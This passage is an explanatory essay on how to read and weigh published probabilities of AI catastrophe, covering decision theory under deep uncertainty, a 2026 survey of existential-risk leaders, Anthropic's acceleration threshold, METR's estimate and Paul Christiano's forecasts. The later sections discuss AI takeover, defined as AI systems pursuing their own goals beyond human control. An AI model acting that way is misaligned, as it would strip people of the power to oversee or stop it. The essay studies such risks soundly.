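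But the sceptic's numbers are incoherent. A 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction after it imply a total risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original figure. To be consistent with that original figure, the sceptic's estimate after the attack can be at most one in 10,000. The error helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had called the risk "negligible" and the attack "worrying".

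Hickman also gives an example of a useful forecast of an unusual event. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure rose to 45% by late January and 70% by February 11, while newspapers were still publishing articles on why there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24. This is a good counterexample to the claim that unusual events can't be forecast. It is less relevant to extinction, because forecasters have no equivalent of troop movements to watch and no one would be left to score the forecast.

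There is a more general reply, which is that a government deciding on a policy can't avoid the question. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would halve the chance p of a catastrophe that the government values at $10 trillion. (All these numbers are invented.) In billions of dollars, the rule is worth its cost if

0.50 × p × 10,000 > 10

which means that p is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that, whether or not anyone says so. Both tournament medians are higher.

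This argument works against someone who weighs costs and benefits, but it doesn't apply to every refusal. A jury can acquit a defendant without thinking him probably innocent, simply because the proof was insufficient, and Narayanan and Kapoor want a similar standard for restrictions on AI. The calculation also needs a reliable estimate that the rule would halve the risk. A commenter on their essay points out that it isn't clear what the risk would be without any safety measures. One can ask what an asteroid would do if nobody intervened, but AI exists only because companies build it, and they already try to make it controllable because customers want products that follow instructions.

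### Policies for a range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Another commenter asked whether the policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, had described AI as "normal" in 2025, though it also counted electricity and the internet as normal.

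Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think that people and organisations, which change slowly, will determine how quickly AI affects society. For example, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. They favour a broad set of defences against AI risks and think the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover.

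One can argue for resilience without choosing between 0.38% and 3%, but the argument still depends on a forecast, because resilience is worth less if AI can overwhelm institutions before they adapt. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test part of that forecast by regularly asking AI agents to do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. That is evidence against AI replacing researchers soon, but METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI can speed up research a good deal without doing all of it.

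### Whether ignorance always has a number

Economists and philosophers debated this question long before AI. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. A champagne maker who knows what share of bottles will burst can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost, but an entrepreneur launching a new kind of business has no such figure for the chance that it will fail.

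John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that we can't always say which of two probabilities is greater. He also distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence behind it. In 1937 he gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years as examples of real uncertainty, and wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people still have to act, and so behave as though they had calculated the probabilities.

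Frank Ramsey, de Finetti and Leonard Savage thought that a rational person can always use a single probability. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had a single probability for every event. On this view, ignorance affects how easily new evidence changes the probability. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses and someone who knows nothing about the coin may both give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. After three more heads, the first should still say about 50%, while the second might reasonably say 80%.

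In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices in which many people break Savage's conditions. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think black has less than a one-in-three chance. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if black has more than a one-in-three chance. They prefer the bets with known odds, and no single probability for black can explain both choices.

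#### Sets of probabilities

Imprecise probability is an attempt to represent deep uncertainty. A person holds a set of probabilities, such as everything from 1% to 50%, instead of a single one. That seems more honest for a question like whether AI will cause human extinction, but it creates problems with learning from evidence and making decisions.

Suppose someone puts the probability of a catastrophe anywhere from 1% to 50%, then sees a warning sign that is five times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by five for every probability in the range, so the range becomes 5% to 83%, which is wider even though the person has learned something. More warning signs would eventually push both ends towards 100%, but someone who starts with every probability between 0% and 100% will still have all of them after any number of signs.

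Irrelevant news can also turn a precise probability into a vague one. Suppose a sealed report contains a yes-or-no answer, and a person's probability for "yes" ranges from 10% to 80%. Someone else, who has read the report, tosses a fair coin out of the person's sight and truthfully tells them, "The coin landed heads if and only if the answer is yes." The person's probability for heads was exactly 50%, but it now has to match their probability for "yes", so it also becomes 10% to 80%.

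In 2010, the philosopher Adam Elga showed how using a range of probabilities can lead to bad choices. In his example, someone is offered two bets on the same event, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second reverses these payoffs. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if the event's probability is given as a range of 10% to 80%, each bet has a negative expected value at one end of the range, so a cautious person who judges each bet by its lowest expected value will refuse both. One answer is to choose a plan for the whole series of bets, but governments seldom know what choices they will face next.

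### Choosing a policy without agreeing on the odds

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, start from the decision instead of the forecast. They define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. All three apply to AI. Their method, robust decision making, looks for a policy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and by different parties' values.

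1. The parties list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, the measures of success they care about, and the ways these might be related.
2. A computer turns the list into hundreds to millions of scenarios. Each combines one guess about how the world works with one strategy.
3. Analysts work out each strategy's regret in each future, which is how much worse it does than the best strategy for that future.
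4. They look for futures in which a promising strategy fails and then change the strategy, often by letting it respond to new information.
5. They add surprises, test the strategy again, and describe the futures in which it still fails, so that whoever adopts it knows what they are betting on.

Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. No fixed policy did well in every scenario. The most robust strategy set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted policy each year to meet them, unless the cost became too high.

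An earlier study by David Robalino and Lempert shows why a good fit to past data isn't enough. They generated 1,611 futures from one model, all consistent with the economic record from 1950 to 2000, yet emissions in the middle of the 21st century differed by up to a factor of ten. A carbon tax combined with subsidies for clean technology usually had less regret than the tax alone, except in futures where new technology spread easily or climate change did little damage.

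The table gives an invented example of how this might work for AI, showing the cost of three policies in two futures. The best policy for the safe future costs nothing there, and the best policy for the dangerous future costs 20 there.

| | Cost if AI is safe | Cost if AI is dangerous | Greatest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on as now | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Pause for years | 30 | 20 | 30 |
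| Prepare now, and restrict AI if warning signs appear | 1 | 40 | 20 |

Preparing is never the best policy once the future is known, but it has the smallest greatest regret. The analysts can then work backwards to the probabilities at which someone should prefer something else. If the chance of the dangerous future is p, preparing has a lower expected cost than carrying on when

1 + 39p < 100p

or when p is above about 1.6%. Pausing becomes better than preparing only when p is above about 59%. People who put the danger at 3% and at 50% can therefore agree on the policy, while someone who puts it at 0.38% should still prefer to carry on. The method reduces how much people have to agree on, but it can't do away with probabilities when their estimates fall on either side of a threshold.

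Choosing which scenarios to include can also reintroduce probabilities. Analysts often favour the strategy that does acceptably well in the largest number of futures. If 900 out of 1,000 simulated futures are safe, that rule works much as if safety had a 90% probability, though nobody has defended that figure. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine in *Tough enough* whether "robust satisficing", or choosing an option that is good enough across many possibilities, is a sound rule for decisions under deep uncertainty. They find that people have stated the rule in several ways, and use decision theory and voting theory to choose between them.

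#### Proposals for AI

Several writers want to apply these ideas to AI. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies to do well in almost all of them. *Rebooting AI Governance* makes a similar case. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) calls for regulators who can act early and on a larger scale as needed, rules that respond quickly to changing conditions, and risk thresholds suited to complex systems.

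*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster, however the development of AGI unfolds, and on keeping its options open. The strategy doesn't depend on winning the race to AGI or slowing it down. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting at which members of Congress and outside experts discussed "no-regrets" actions to prepare for misuse, proliferation and loss of control.

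Taken literally, "no regrets" rules out every preparation in the table, because even the cheap ones would cost something in a safe future. A full analysis for AI would also need a model of how companies, governments and AI systems affect one another, and the people who disagree about the probabilities also disagree about these interactions. Robust decision making can use several rival models side by side, but it can't test a policy against a danger that none of them includes.

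### Reporting confidence separately

A forecaster can also publish a judgement of the evidence along with the probability. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) should do this. IPCC reports use one scale for likelihood, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. They use a separate scale for confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence depends on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree, and is not given as a percentage.

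On these scales, heads on a fair coin is "about as likely as not", with very high confidence. The LEAP experts' 40% for AGI by 2050 falls into the same likelihood band, but it is hard to justify more than low confidence in it. Keynes made a similar distinction between probability and weight. Knowing the confidence level helps a reader judge how much the number might change with new evidence, and so whether it might be worth waiting before doing something irreversible.

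Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that authors consider judging cause and effect separately when one finding depends on another. Someone could then have high confidence that an event would do great damage and low confidence that it will happen. An AI forecast would then judge whether ASI will arrive separately from what would follow if it did.

*Confident, likely, or both* reports criticism that authors applied the system inconsistently in the IPCC's fifth assessment and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. AI forecasters would probably find the terms harder to use consistently than climate scientists, who have decades of shared data.

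The guidance also tells authors to describe the evidence and the agreement, instead of giving a number, where the evidence isn't robust and agreement isn't high. For extinction caused by AI, the description would presumably be "limited evidence, low agreement". Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that, but an official deciding whether to spend $10 billion on the safety rule would still have to judge whether the chance is above 0.2%.

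## How to examine a published probability

Readers usually see a probability in a headline or quotation, without the definitions and assumptions behind it. They can find most of what is missing, or learn that the forecaster never supplied it, by asking six questions.

1. What event does the forecast cover, and who decides whether it happened? Two people can give the same percentage for different events, and if nobody has named a judge, they may still be arguing after the deadline.
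2. What does the forecaster hold fixed? A figure that assumes undisrupted science, or development at full speed, is a conditional probability and can be far from the overall one.
3. Does each condition have its own probability? If it does, and there is also a figure for the case where the condition fails, a reader can recombine the parts and substitute other values. If not, the most a reader can do is work out limits.
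4. Which inputs did somebody measure, which did somebody judge, and how far does the result move across the values that informed critics defend? To find out, change one input at a time. If a judged input moves the result tenfold, precise measurements of the others give the result little support.
5. What observation within two years would change it? Governments and companies will make most of their decisions about AI long before 2100, so a forecast that nothing could correct until then is hard to use.
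6. Has anyone scored the method or the forecaster on similar questions? A good record is the main reason to trust a judgement that one can't check, but it covers only questions like the ones in the record.

A probability can do poorly on several of these checks and still be useful. Nobody has scored Carlsmith's accuracy on questions like the one behind his 5% estimate for an AI catastrophe, but he published every step of the estimate, so his critics could find exactly where they disagreed with him.

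### A survey of AI safety leaders

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers surveyed the attendees and later published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication.

| | Median | Mean | Middle half of answers | Full range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
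| Chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14% to 50% | 5% to 95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance | 2033 | 2034 | 2031 to 2036 | 2027 to 2045 |
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance (48 answers) | 2030 | 2030 | 2028 to 2031 | 2026 to 2040 |

#### The event

The full wording of the first question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" It doesn't mention AI. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, but one wrote that most of their probability of full extinction came from other things, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Quoting the 25% as the leaders' estimate of the risk from AI therefore adds a cause that was not in the question.

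The 25% isn't a chance of extinction either. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One took it to mean that humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive. Another asked how much control most people have over their lives even today.

AGI meant AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people can do them. The definition was met if someone could build the machines, even if nobody had. This event is clearer than disempowerment, but nobody was appointed to judge it, and a judge would have to decide whether someone could build machines that don't yet exist, such as a robot barber. Some respondents said the manual jobs made their dates later, in one case by one to three years.

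#### The conditions

The survey stated no conditions, so its figures are unconditional in form. But each respondent had to decide whether to allow for a war, a treaty or a long pause in AI development, and nobody asked what they had decided. Members of the AI Futures Project, who forecast AI for a living, found in August that they had not thought much about slowdowns, so some of the 59 attendees probably had not either.

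The organisers also didn't ask for the chance of disaster if AGI arrives, but a reader can work out limits for it. Suppose a respondent gives a 25% chance of disaster and a 95% chance of AGI before 2100. (The 95% is invented, but everyone in the survey gave AGI at least even odds by 2045.) If there is no risk without AGI, the chance of disaster given AGI is 0.25 / 0.95, or about 26%. If disaster is certain without AGI, it is (0.25 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 21%. The answer is therefore between about 21% and 26%, close to the original 25%.

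This helps to locate the disagreement with other forecasters. Take someone who accepts the 26%, gives AGI only 80%, as the LEAP experts did, and allows a 2% risk without it. Their overall figure is

0.80 × 0.26 + 0.20 × 0.02 ≈ 0.21

Doubt about whether AGI will arrive this century hardly lowers the estimate. People who estimate 1% or 5% must disagree with the attendees about what happens after AGI arrives.

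#### The inputs and the choice of people

Every input to these figures is a judgement. The survey collected no arguments, so a reader can't vary their steps, but can compare the answers with those of other informed people. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI. Choosing a different group of specialists divides the median by five, even though the AI researchers' question covered fewer causes.

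Several readers of the survey objected to its sample. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, had recommended essays promoting some of those views, and had then presented the results as what leaders in the field think. He guessed that the invited group represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. If the other 70% had a mean of 10% (an invented figure), the mean for the whole field would be about 17% instead of 34%. An organiser replied that many attendees had thought about the questions long before and had probably answered before reading the essays. This reply does not address the objection to how people were invited.

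titotal pointed out that selection probably affects the AGI dates too, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to make a career of AI safety. Another reader agreed that the survey understates the spread of views, and cited the forecasts that Kokotajlo and Lifland had made for superintelligence in January 2026. Their ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from 2027 to 2195 and from 2028 to 2165. But those ranges describe how unsure one person is, while the survey's range of 2031 to 2036 describes how much people's middle estimates differ. Fifty-nine people could all name 2033 and each be unsure by a century.

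The reader then made a fairer comparison, using AI Impacts' survey. The middle half of respondents' median dates for full automation spanned more than 75 years, from about 2045 to some time after 2120, compared with five years among the attendees. Part of the difference arises because the survey asked about every job instead of 90% of them, and the AI researchers also answered more than two years earlier, but neither seems enough to explain the gap. The objection is right, and it applies even more to the dates than to the risk estimates, which already run from 5% to 95%.

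#### What could change the figures, and who has checked them

The organisers didn't ask what evidence would change anyone's mind. For the AGI dates, a reader can work some of it out. Suppose a respondent gave AGI a 10% chance by early 2028 and 50% by 2033. If it hasn't arrived by early 2028, the chance of its arriving by 2033 falls only to

(0.50 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 0.44

so two years without AGI would be weak evidence. Measurements of how fast AI is improving should be more informative, though Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

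Even learning the date of AGI might not help much in judging the risk estimates. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. A better survey would have asked respondents for warning signs, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for its conditional trees.

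Nobody has published a forecasting record for this group, and outsiders can't build one for individuals because the published answers are anonymous. Outsiders could eventually score the group's forecast dates, but the scores would be little help in judging the 25%, because accuracy on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk.

### Anthropic's threshold

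In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This is a forecast, even without a percentage, so the questions about the event, the conditions and the measured inputs all apply.

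The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines two ways to meet the threshold. One is for AI to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the other has two parts.

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. It compares this with the rate it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.
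- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the threshold. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, so twice the rate is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

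Counting expectations is reasonable because a company that waits for the acceleration to happen may not have time to build the safeguards it needs. But the policy doesn't specify a probability or a date for "expect", so one reader might take it to mean 51% within three years and another 95% within six months.

METR's estimate, published five days before the filing, concerns past progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports most of the figures below, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports the last one.

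| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times |
| Anthropic's own combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| One indicator in the private version of Anthropic's August report | 1.97 times |

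Most of these ranges include the threshold of 2, so whether anyone has observed a doubling depends on the analysis. In the policy's example, 1.4 times the normal rate would be equivalent to a 22-fold annual increase in computing power, and 1.9 times to a 65-fold increase. METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

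The policy requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible. METR's guess of about 80% easily meets that requirement, so the exact share matters less than the pace.

The closest thing to a record is the company's previous public statement on the subject. In August the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

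METR's findings therefore make Anthropic's expectation more credible but don't establish it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But METR did not publish forecasts for future models, and its evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can check whether benchmark scores rise as much over the next year as they used to in two years. This check will be less reliable if the benchmarks become too easy to show improvement, and METR says Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

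In the filing, Anthropic states that it expects AI to double its rate of progress, not that it has observed this. METR estimates, with uncertainty, that the rate has already roughly doubled.

### A "high risk" of takeover

Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that same week. He helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that Christiano opened with the point he considered most important, that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years.

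Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and people are as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the American military. The definition doesn't require any deaths, though he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover.

"High" doesn't translate into a number. People call a risk high when it is probable, but also when it is improbable and terrible. For example, most passengers would refuse to board a plane that had a 5% chance of crashing. When asked what he meant by "high", Christiano said it was hard to say. He did estimate that a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow development and that the overall risk was therefore lower, but he thought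 it would remain exceptionally high even then.

To turn this into an overall probability, one needs the chance of full-speed development and the risk if development slows, and Christiano gave neither. If both the chance of full speed and the risk at full speed are 50%, and the risk with a slowdown is 20% (two of these three figures are invented), then

0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.35

Someone who thinks a slowdown is 90% likely would get 23% from the same two risks.

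A week after the first lecture, Christiano gave more figures in an interview, which Patel (2026) published with a transcript as *Paul Christiano*. He said the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the sentence comparing 10% with 1% in full, but its headline is more precise than that sentence, because on a logarithmic scale anything above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1%.

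These figures fit together fairly well. A 50% chance over three years corresponds to a constant risk of about 21% a year, which could reasonably count as "significantly more" than 10%. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, the figures also imply that superintelligence developed at full speed would take over more than 30% of the time, since 0.10 / 0.33 ≈ 0.30. No one has measured that number, which depends on Christiano's view of how well researchers could control such a system.

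In a subheading, Wells misreports Christiano as having said that AI will probably kill most of us. Christiano said that for most people in the room, the most likely reason they will die is an AI accident. If a person has a 30% chance of dying because of AI, 25% from heart disease, 25% from cancer and 20% from everything else, AI is the most likely cause of death, but there is a 70% chance that the person will die of something else.

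The figure for superintelligence is the easiest to test. Christiano gives it a 33% chance of arriving by November 2027. If someone else gives it 1%, its arrival by then would favour Christiano by about 33 to one, while its absence would favour the other person by only about 1.5 to one (0.99 / 0.67). If developers slow down, Christiano's forecast is void, and somebody would have to decide whether a delay like Anthropic's six weeks counts as a slowdown.

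His views have also changed. The summary of an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, gives his timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, but doesn't say what event they refer to. He now attributes part of his concern to METR's finding and to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. This shows that he changes his estimates in response to evidence, but it doesn't show how accurate they have been. His experience in AI research is a good reason to take seriously his account of how a takeover could happen, but a weaker reason to prefer his 10% to someone else's 1%.

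### Reporting a number

A writer can attach most of this information to a figure in a few sentences. The survey's headline result might read:

In February 2026, 59 attendees of a meeting for leaders in existential-risk work gave a median chance of 25% that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, from any cause. Half the answers were between 14% and 50%. These are personal judgements, and nobody asked the attendees what they assumed about regulation or a pause in AI development. The group is probably more worried than AI researchers in general, who in 2023 gave a median of 5% for a similar outcome caused by AI. No published record shows how accurate either group is on questions like this.
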